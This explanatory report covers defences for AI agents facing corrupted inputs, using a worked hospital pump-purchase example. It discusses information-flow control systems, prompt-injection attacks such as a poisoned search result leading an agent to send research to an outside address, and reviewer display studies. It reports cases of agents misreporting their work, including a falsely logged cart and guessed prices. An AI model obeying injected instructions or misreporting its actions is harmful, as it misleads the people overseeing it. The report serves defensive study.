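*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to language model agents. It also describes a richer label that lists everyone who could have written the data. When software combines two values, it merges their lists.

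For the pump purchase, the labels pass through the calculation as follows:

| Value | Source | Label | Who could have shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pump: $2,000, fails at 1% a year | Hospital records | Trusted | Hospital |
| Cost of a failure: $10,000 | Hospital accounts | Trusted | Hospital |
| New pump's price: $1,800 | Supplier's binding quote | Trusted | Supplier |
| New pump's failure rate: 0.4% | Supplier's file | Untrusted | Supplier |
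| Current pump's five-year cost: $2,500 | Calculation | Trusted | Hospital |
| New pump's five-year cost: $2,000 | Calculation | Untrusted | Hospital, supplier |
| Saving of $500 a pump | Calculation | Untrusted | Hospital, supplier |
| Recommendation to buy | Comparison | Untrusted | Hospital, supplier |

The price and the failure rate both come from the supplier, but they get different labels. The supplier is a proper authority on its own price because it has to honour its quote. However, it gains from reporting a low failure rate and loses nothing under the contract if the figure is false. Whether to trust a figure therefore depends on what the hospital uses it for as well as who supplied it.

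Under this rule a label can go down but never up. If the agent averages the supplier's 0.4% with a figure from an independent hospital, the average is still untrusted, which is sensible because the supplier can move it by changing its own number. If the manager replaces 0.4% with the other hospital's 4%, the new cost of $3,800 no longer depends on the supplier's file, so it gets a better label.

Sometimes a person has good reason to raise the trust label on data without replacing the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user endorse untrusted data, which it then treats as trusted. In the paper's example, a harmless email contains ten tasks, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

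Endorsement saves work, but it relies heavily on a single decision. If a manager endorses the supplier's file without checking it, the 0.4% figure becomes trusted, and so does the recommendation. The log should therefore record who endorsed the file and what evidence they had.

### How current systems track data through an agent

Software can easily carry labels through arithmetic, but doing so through a language model is hard. When a model reads ten documents and writes a paragraph, software can't tell which documents shaped which words. The safe choice is to give the paragraph the least trusted label of anything the model has read, but then everything the agent writes after reading one page from the supplier would be labeled untrusted.

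CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted documents but can't instruct the first. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags before every tool call.

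For the pumps, the plan might be to read the failure rate, calculate both costs and recommend the cheaper pump. An instruction hidden in the supplier's file could not add a step to this plan, but the false 0.4% would still enter the calculation because reading the rate is one of the steps. CaMeL's defense against a corrupted premise is the tag, which would link the rate and everything calculated from it to the supplier's file.

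The fixed plan also limits what the agent can do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, while keeping task performance comparable. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a later benchmark of open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed.

Fides, the system built by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides untrusted data in named variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading. The model can open a variable if it needs the contents, but its later actions then carry the untrusted label. Before any consequential action, Fides checks the labels against a policy. In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none when Fides enforced its policies.

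Fides can also ask a separate model a yes-or-no question about hidden data. A gate meant to catch false premises should keep the untrusted label on the answer, however short it is. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept such an answer even from an untrusted source, because a single yes or no can hardly carry a hidden instruction, but the answer can still be false. A wrong answer to "Is the new pump cheaper over five years?" costs the hospital $260,000.

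### Influence without copying

Suppose a planted review criticises a third manufacturer, and because of it the agent leaves that manufacturer's pump out of the comparison. Nothing from the review appears in the proposal, so every premise on the screen could have a correct label even though the review had narrowed the manager's options.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not the effect of data on which step the agent takes next. They argue that a stricter guarantee would block too much ordinary work.

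Cai and colleagues look for such influence after the run. Their program, NeuroTaint, first checks whether the source's content appears in the action, even in paraphrase. If it doesn't, the program removes or neutralises the suspected source and assesses whether the agent would still have acted the same way. In one of their cases, a poisoned search result made an agent send its research to an outside address instead of running a program. The result had changed which tool the agent chose, so a search for copied text would have missed the connection.

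On 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and Fides scored 0.522 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real influences a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Cai and colleagues built the test set around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find, so the gap probably overstates its advantage elsewhere. NeuroTaint works from finished logs, so to help at an approval gate, it would have to run after the agent writes the proposal and before the manager decides.

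The hospital could run a simpler version of the test by asking the agent for several new proposals with the review and several without it. One of each would not be enough, because an agent's proposals can vary from run to run.

Telling the agent which sources to distrust and relying on it to ignore them would be easier. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, and checked its choice of tool and two of the values it passed to that tool. They then added a statement that either supported the right choice or competed with it. They presented the statement once with a trusted source marker and once with an untrusted one, and changed nothing else.

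Across five openly available models, the two versions led to different choices in 5.4% of cases with competing statements and 1.7% of cases with supporting ones. A good agent should give an untrusted statement less weight, so the 5.4% is not an error rate. Changing the marker from trusted to untrusted turned a wrong choice into a right one in 4.0% of cases and a right choice into a wrong one in 1.2%.

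More worryingly, the models chose wrongly 9.5% of the time when a competing statement marked as untrusted was added, compared with 6.7% without it. Explicit rules about which sources could decide the matter helped, since the error rate with the untrusted statement was 14.9% without them. The models therefore used the warning but did not fully ignore the untrusted statement.

A correct answer can also hide this kind of dependence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old note listed four. The model chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old note, it chose two again.

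These tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so the rates don't predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The source marker was just a line of text, and the five models were well behind the best systems of late 2026. Stronger models may do better, but a hospital has little reason to rely on that when software outside the model can keep the source labels.

### What a label leaves open

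A premise's origin does not establish whether it is true. The supplier's figure might be accurate, and the hospital's own maintenance records might be wrong because staff logged failures under the wrong model. An untrusted label means only that an interested party could have influenced the figure.

Labels also depend on someone deciding correctly which sources to trust. If someone labels the supplier's website as trusted, the false rate will pass every check. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That suited an experiment, but a hospital doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

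A label also becomes useless if nearly every proposal carries it. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is corrupted and every corrupted proposal has an "untrusted" label. If 95% of sound proposals also have the label, a labeled proposal has only a 1.05% chance of being corrupted, compared with 1% for proposals overall. If 20% of sound proposals have it, the chance is 4.8%.

Strict labelling can easily produce the first situation. When Costa and colleagues enforced their policies on a basic agent, its completion rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, because reading one untrusted item restricted what the agent could do next. Fides completed 52.5% under the same kind of policy. These tests used GPT-4o. A newer model did better with Fides, but many of the banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. Sending every blocked action to a person instead would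 create the stream of prompts that people learn to approve without reading.

Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number of approval requests by telling the agent about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. Their agent needed human approval up to 1.9 times less often than Fides. They calculated this on tasks without attacks and assumed that the person would approve every request, so the result measures how often the system interrupts people, not how well they review.

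To guard against corrupted premises, the hospital could show a prominent warning only for untrusted values that could reverse the decision, such as the new pump's failure rate. The log would still label an unverified claim about the colour of the pump's casing, but the screen would not show that label. Managers might not use the warning even when they see it.

### When the screen is false

Accurate records don't help if an attacker controls the screen that displays them. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

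Bybit's approval gate required at least three people to sign a transaction from its wallet, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven countries that tracks violations of sanctions on North Korea, reports that the attackers broke into the company that provided the wallet software and altered its web interface. Bybit's authorised signers saw a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet.

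No AI wrote that transaction, and the signers may have reasoned well about the transfer shown on their screens. Extra signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same compromised interface. A hospital that asks three managers to approve the pump order on one web page has the same weakness, because someone who controls that page could change the order or relabel the supplier's file as hospital data.

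The signers could also have checked the transaction on a separate hardware device. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, as saying they approved it without verifying its full details there. A second display therefore helps only if it shows the real action in a form people can understand, and if they read it.

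The hospital's purchasing system could send the final order to a second device without passing it through the agent or its approval page. Before the order goes out, the manager would have to enter the supplier, quantity and total price shown on that device. The device could also show the source of the failure rate, taken directly from the protected log.

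## Showing sources and assumptions to the reviewer

Even when the log is accurate and the screen is genuine, the manager still has to notice that the 0.4% came from the supplier and act on it. A provenance display is any part of the reviewer's screen that shows where a premise came from, such as a citation or a trust label. Designers have built several kinds, which differ in the types of corruption they could reveal.

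### What each display could expose

The entries in this table follow from how each display works. Researchers have tested few of them.

| Display | What the manager sees | Corruption it could expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation link | A link from the 0.4% to the supplier's file | An invented source, or one that gives a different figure | A false figure in the file itself |
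| Passage matched to each claim | The sentence from the file beside the claim | A dropped qualification, such as "in the first year" | A false sentence, or later years that the supplier left out |
| Annotated record of steps | The pages the agent opened, with the relevant parts highlighted | An odd detour, or a search for independent data that found nothing | False content that the agent read in the ordinary way |
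| Trust label | A mark showing that the supplier could have shaped the figure | Dependence on an interested party | Whether the figure is true, and any error in a trusted source |
| Requirements and assumptions | What the answer had to satisfy and what the agent took for granted | A gap that the agent filled with a guess | An assumption that nobody listed |

Links, matched passages and records of steps help the manager check the proposal against what the agent read, but that check doesn't reveal whether a file was falsified. A trust label or a list of assumptions can at least show the manager that the decision depends on trusting the supplier.

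### Links that few people open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An answer could come with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

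| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped people judge both right and wrong answers. Explanations made them accept more of both, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain on wrong answers.

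The rejection rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When it gave no explanation, sources raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of those final answers were wrong.

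Whether to add the explanation depends on how much a rejection costs. Suppose these rates held at a gate where one proposal in a hundred is corrupted. Showing sources alone would then be better only if missing a corrupted proposal cost at least 74 times as much as rejecting a sound one. The pump purchase, with a possible loss of $260,000, meets that condition if a rejection only triggers a $500 check, but not if it cancels a good purchase that would have saved $100,000.

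Of the 308 participants, 189 (61%) opened no links in any of the four tasks that had them, and people opened at least one link in only 26% of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. But they still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, and Kim and colleagues had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate.

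Another measurement of clicking is even lower. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that 1 percent of users followed a link inside Google's AI summaries. This is a poor estimate for an approval gate, because a manager spending $360,000 has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe, but it does suggest what habits reviewers bring to the task.

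Layout changes how much of a source people see without clicking. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports an experiment in which 394 people researched a policy question with a chatbot and wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts. People moved the mouse over source cards about 24 to 27 times when the cards were always visible, in a sidebar or below the answer, but only about four or five times when the cards were hidden until they clicked or hovered. Some of those movements were probably the mouse crossing a card on its way elsewhere. Average clicks per person stayed between 0.32 and 0.85 in every layout.

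In a related experiment with 372 people, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) found that when answers contained many citations, people who used a sidebar aligned with the text wrote essays that software scored higher for critical thinking. In the 2025 experiment, however, the sidebar was the only layout that increased people's agreement with the claims they were reading about. A visible source may help people think and also persuade them, and neither experiment planted a false source.

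It seems sensible for an approval screen to show, beside the figure, who wrote the source, who controls it and what it says. A manager who never opens the source would still see the word "supplier" next to the 0.4%.

### When a link reassures by being there

Links can make readers trust an answer more even if they never check them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants trusted answers with reference links more than the same answers without them, and the increase was no smaller when the links were broken, invalid or invented.

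Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found the same effect with a live chatbot, where even randomly chosen citations raised trust. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, or these participants may have checked because they already had doubts.

These experiments measured trust, so they don't show how many people would have approved a bad proposal. They are closer than most to what a reviewer faces at an approval gate, because the sources themselves were defective. But a falsified file is harder to detect than a broken or irrelevant link, because it looks normal even when the reviewer opens it.

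A reviewer also learns little from a link about who wrote the page behind it. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined four AI search engines and found that AI had generated about 16% of the sources they cited on politics, health and the environment. AI-written pages may be accurate, but they are easy to produce. A supplier could publish its 0.4% figure on several sites, and the manager would see several links to what was really one source. Software could partly guard against this by grouping pages that repeat a figure from the same origin.

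### Contradictions that reviewers overlook

Reviewers can sometimes find the error using only what is on the display. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent put the share at roughly half.

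People rejected 30.3% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, people agreed with about 70% of the answers that the numbers on the screen disproved.

Software can compare every figure in the proposal with those in the files the agent read and highlight any conflicts. This would expose a careless falsification, but not one made consistently across the proposal and the files.

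### Matching each claim to a passage

A display can show the passage that supports each claim, so the manager doesn't have to search a forty-page file for the right sentence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people judging whether an AI had extracted information correctly: the full source text, retrieved passages and an AI explanation. With passages, people were about as accurate as with the full text, and faster. Explanations were also quick to use, but people who had them were less likely to detect errors.

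This is good evidence for showing reviewers the source passages when the risk is that a proposal misreports them, for example by dropping the words "in the first year of service".

*PaperTrail* describes a more ambitious version, in which software breaks both the AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. Claims in the answer that the papers don't support stand out, and relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red cards. The red cards are useful because omissions are hard to notice. They could show the manager a recall that the agent never reported, but only if the supplier hadn't removed it from its file.

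In the test, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA each did two editing tasks, one with the new claim-by-claim display and one with ordinary source citations. Both tasks used AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. Participants' trust in the AI averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the display and 4.22 with citations, but they kept about as much of its text either way. On a scale where 1 means no edits, reliance was 0.75 with the display and 0.73 with citations, a difference well within chance.

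The participants' comments suggest why. More than half mentioned the time limit of about twenty minutes per task, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The software took around 90 seconds to respond. Participants found the screen cluttered and rated the software less usable than the plain citations.

The amount of editing is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people may leave a paragraph alone after checking that it is correct, or rewrite it and keep the error. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, for reasons such as rushing or entering gibberish, so ordinary users might engage even less. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an approval screen by whether it makes reviewers more sceptical, since a manager can feel uneasy about the 0.4% and still sign the order.

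Matching software also misses claims. In one of the PaperTrail team's own checks, it recovered 88% of the claims human annotators had marked, and in another, 62% of a reference list written by an AI model. A premise the software misses gets no card, and the manager may take the missing card to mean that nothing needs checking.

Most importantly, the system checks the AI against the source papers and treats those papers as true. The proposal's figure would therefore match the supplier's false one and appear as supported.

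### Records of what the agent did

An annotated record shows the agent's steps and points to the evidence for each one. It works well when the mistake is in the steps. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot made claims about data and cited the analysis steps and results behind them. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate than they did with no explanation.

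Records of what web agents did are longer and harder to use. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total.

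In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a restaurant's online shopping cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained two.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays for their second study. The first was a flowchart of the steps. The second was a short text that cited screenshots for its statements. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the times include the time participants spent thinking aloud.

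| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display was tested on different tasks, and the list of requirements may have had the easier ones. Even if the tasks were equally hard, a gap as large as 9 versus 15 out of 23 would arise by chance about one time in ten. People also spent the most time with the display that had the best results.

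Participants' comments are more useful than the percentages. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often gave the agent's sensible procedure as the reason. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The pump agent's procedure would look just as sensible. Another participant recognized the limits of citations: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

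### Requirements, assumptions and false check marks

Participants liked the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. For the pumps, the manager would learn more from a line reading "No failure data from other hospitals found" than from another page of successful steps.

The third study combined these ideas in one screen and compared it with Magentic-UI's ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The new screen listed requirements and assumptions, linked them to highlighted passages in the record, and marked each requirement with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross.

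People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% with the old screen to 77.1% with the new one. Based on the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen. The small gain came entirely from right answers, because people rejected two of them with the old screen and none with the new one.

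When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new screen, rating their confidence at an average of 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old screen. Each average comes from only 11 judgements, and the confidence interval for the effect only just excludes zero. Participants could browse the web freely, and many did the tasks themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the screens.

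The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent's record listed a requirement as met, the screen showed a green check, even if the agent had not met it. This was realistic, since software that reads the agent's record would often show the same false checks. The researchers suggest that these checks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence.

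If a source file has been falsified, an agent can mislead the reviewer even when it reports its own work accurately. Suppose one requirement is "Find the new pump's yearly failure rate". The agent finds 0.4% in the supplier's falsified file, so the check mark for that requirement is accurate. But the manager may take the check mark to mean that the rate is correct. A display that repeats the agent's account shows the one unverified figure as a claim, a citation and a check mark, which can look like three pieces of evidence.

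The screen should therefore give separate marks for finding a figure and confirming it. A figure found in the supplier's file would get a grey mark. It would get a green mark only if somebody had compared it with a source outside the supplier's control, and the software should take that information from its own log. The new pump's failure rate would then have no green mark.

Participants in the third study also tended to verify what was easy. Nine of the twelve checked things such as calculations, and participants often missed errors elsewhere. A manager reviewing the pump proposal could easily do the same, because its multiplication takes a minute to check and is correct. A program can check the arithmetic before the manager sees the screen and show the result in one line, so the manager can spend the time on the premises.

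### Trust labels and sources that are false

Software that tracks data through an agent can label a figure as untrusted, but reviewers still have to interpret the label. The closest evidence comes from two other features that Li and Aral tested. In one, the search engine highlighted text in orange where the AI was unsure and, for some participants, in green where it was confident. Highlighting lowered trust in the whole answer, even when it included green. Colours may therefore make people warier of the whole answer without showing them which sentence to doubt.

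In the other, a line stated what share of users had found the answer helpful. The researchers drew these percentages at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others. Low percentages reduced trust, although they were unrelated to the answer's quality. If reviewers respond this readily to a meaningless label, a mistaken "trusted" mark on the supplier's file could do real damage.

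It is hard to find published experiments that place a trust label beside a falsified source and count how many reviewers notice the falsification. Li, Dai and colleagues tested alerts that appeared over compromised inputs, but those alerts did not label individual sources.

The tests of links, passages and lists described above measured ordinary AI errors. The source was generally right and the AI's answer was wrong, so a person who opened the source had a chance to see the conflict. A falsified file would not conflict with an answer based on it. People rejected 32% of wrong answers when shown sources and caught 65% when shown requirements and assumptions, but they would probably catch fewer if the source were falsified.

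### A display for the pump purchase

A better screen would show the manager which premise to check and where to check it. It could rank premises by how much they affect the decision and how weak their sources are. The following design is an untested illustration.

A program can calculate how much each premise influences the decision. The new pump's price is $700 below the current pump's five-year cost, and its failures over that time cost $50,000 times its yearly failure rate, so the decision reverses at a yearly failure rate of $700 ÷ $50,000 = 1.4%. The program can find the break-even value for every premise by holding the others at their proposed values. It can also calculate how the saving changes across the range of values that are plausible given the premise's source. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example.

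| Premise | Proposed value | Break-even value | Plausible range and source | Saving per pump over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pump's failure rate | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% to 4%, supplier's file | −$1,300 to $600 |
| Current pump's failure rate | 1% | 0% | 0.5% to 2%, maintenance records | $250 to $1,000 |
| Cost of a failure | $10,000 | None | $5,000 to $20,000, hospital accounts | $350 to $800 |
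| Period of use | 5 years | None | 3 to 8 years, hospital's plans | $380 to $680 |
| Current pump's price | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,950 to $2,050, invoices | $450 to $550 |
| New pump's price | $1,800 | $2,300 | $1,800, binding quote | $500 |

The new pump's failure rate goes first because it is the only assumption whose plausible range includes a loss. Break-even values alone would put the pump's price above it, since a 28% price rise would cancel the saving, while the failure rate would have to be three and a half times the stated figure. But the supplier must honour its quoted price and is not bound by the stated failure rate.

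The top of the manager's screen might then read:

> The first claim to check is the new pump's failure rate, given as 0.4% a year. The purchase loses money if the true rate is above 1.4%. The figure comes from page 3 of a reliability file on the website of the supplier, which controls the file and profits from the sale. The figure is unconfirmed, as the agent looked for data from other hospitals and found none. The proposal also assumes that the rate stays the same for all five years. The reviewer can check the figure with the maintenance department of a hospital that already uses this pump.

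The remaining premises would follow in a compact list, with the matched passages and the agent's full record one click away.

The assumption should have its own line because this could help the reviewer notice that a true figure covers too little time. Suppose the 0.4% failure rate is correct but applies only to the first year. The saving disappears once expected failures reach 0.07 per pump over five years. The first year accounts for 0.004, which leaves 0.066 for the other four, or 1.65% a year. The manager could ask the supplier for the later years' failure rates and treat a refusal as a reason to wait.

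The hospital should supply the source that the manager checks. If the agent takes a contact from the supplier's file, the manager may phone a customer whom the supplier chose. A purchasing department could keep its own list of hospitals and registers for each type of equipment, and the software could insert the right entry.

The ranges are the weakest part of the method, because someone has to decide how wrong a supplier's file could be. If the upper limit for the failure rate were 1.2% instead of 4%, the calculation would no longer show a possible loss, and the warning would disappear. The hospital could base its ranges on earlier purchases by comparing what suppliers promised with what its maintenance staff later recorded. Until it has such records, it could put at the top any figure that comes only from the seller and could reverse the decision, however plausible the figure looks.

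Testing premises one at a time also misses errors that change the result only in combination. The hospital still saves $200 a pump if the new pump really fails at 1% a year, and $250 if the current pump really fails at 0.5%, but it loses $50 if both are true. Someone who can alter two inputs could keep each within its safe range, so the program should also vary premises together, especially those the same party could have influenced.

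A ranked list draws attention away from the premises at the bottom. If an intruder has altered the hospital's own maintenance records, the screen will show them as a strong source and the manager will probably skip them. The program that ranks the premises should therefore run outside the agent, and the hospital should occasionally have someone check a premise chosen at random from the whole list, including those marked safe.

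## Giving the reviewer a case against the proposal

Putting the supplier's 0.4% figure at the top of the screen shows the manager where to look, but the only argument on the screen still favours buying. A designer could add an adversarial summary, a short text by a person or a second AI that makes the best case against the proposal. Experiments with people give this idea moderate support. How much the summary would help with a corrupted premise depends mostly on what its writer has read.

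### Forms the case can take

For the pump purchase, the hospital could choose among four forms:

- A critic lists the flaws in the proposal, such as the missing number of pumps behind the 0.4%.
- One AI writes the best case for each pump, and the manager reads the two side by side.
- In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and a person judges between them.
- A second AI works out its own recommendation without seeing the proposal, and the manager compares the two.

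Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and a person judges it. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign the AI its answer, which is wrong half the time. An ordinary approval gate resembles consultancy, because the agent argues for its own proposal and nobody replies. An adversarial summary shown without the agent's case would also be consultancy, but it would argue for rejection.

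### What the critic has read

Suppose the critic reads the proposal and the supplier's file and nothing else. It might write:

> The saving depends on a failure rate that only the supplier reports. The file does not give the number of pumps observed or the length of the observation. If the true rate is above 1.4% a year, the hospital loses money.

This is correct, and it directs the manager to the right premise. But like the agent's own rationale, it would read the same if the 0.4% figure were true, so it isn't evidence that the file is false. A critic that sees only these documents can attack the reasoning but can't discover that the rate is really 4%.

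Suppose the critic can also read the maintenance records of another hospital, which has run 50 of the new pumps for two years and logged four failures. That is a failure rate of 4% a year. At the supplier's rate, the expected number of failures over those two years would be 0.4, and the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 1,300.

These records should change the manager's mind. Four failures are about 273 times as likely at a rate of 4% as at 0.4%. If the manager started with odds of 1 to 99 that the file was false and the true rate was 4%, the failures raise those odds to 273 to 99, a chance of about 73%.

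A critic without such records can ask, "How many of these pumps do you run, for how long, and how many have failed?" The critic doesn't need to know the answer to see that it matters. A maintenance department can answer the question, but the manager still has to call and ask.

An AI critic's knowledge of similar pumps from its training is only a weak second source, since it may be out of date and may not cover a new pump model. A second copy of the purchasing agent adds nothing here, because it has the same training and has read the same file.

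### Early debates about a hidden text

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They expected it to be harder to convince someone of a lie than to refute the lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, trace the mixed results that followed. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not fully access. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate did better than consultancy. Many of the judges' errors in consultancies with human experts arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

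Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden text in 2024 and found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong. When Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text that year and used weaker AI models as judges, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used weaker judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it showed that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

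Debate therefore seems to work by giving the judge missing information. The hidden texts in these experiments were genuine, so the debater with the right answer could draw on real evidence. A falsified text would reverse that advantage. The AI defending the new pump could quote page 3 of the supplier's file, and the AI defending the current pump would have nothing to quote against it.

### Debate compared with a one-sided argument

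Carro and colleagues tested debate on non-experts who often held mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate and were not allowed to look anything up.

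The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028 after correction for the number of tests). However, the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and the gap between the two groups' final scores would arise by chance about one time in four. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. After a debate, people gave up 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones. After a one-sided argument, they gave up wrong and right answers at similar rates (41% and 44%).

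One-sided arguments also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

A final score of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is not clearly better than chance. Debate mostly corrected misconceptions that had put people below 50% at first. It could do this because the AI arguing for the true answer could cite relevant facts, such as that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered commercial service in 1976. A critic of the pump purchase has no comparable fact to cite unless it has a source besides the supplier's file.

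This study also isn't a good reason for the manager to hand the judging to another AI. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued from real reference sources, and participants could question it between rounds. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

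People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of 232 debates and 22.9% of 227 consultancies, which was the clearest difference between the two formats. This gap is very unlikely to be chance, even though the sessions are not fully independent, since each person judged several claims. Sceptics were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy (69.0% against 64.3%), but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

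In the same data, participants who had the right answer kept it in only 49.3% of 140 sessions when a consultant argued against it. A persuasive critic could likewise talk a manager out of a sound purchase, so the case against a proposal should always appear with the case for it.

### Two-sided arguments and online research

A purchasing agent is usually right, so a consultant that is wrong half the time is a poor model of one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic situation in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three questions in four. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

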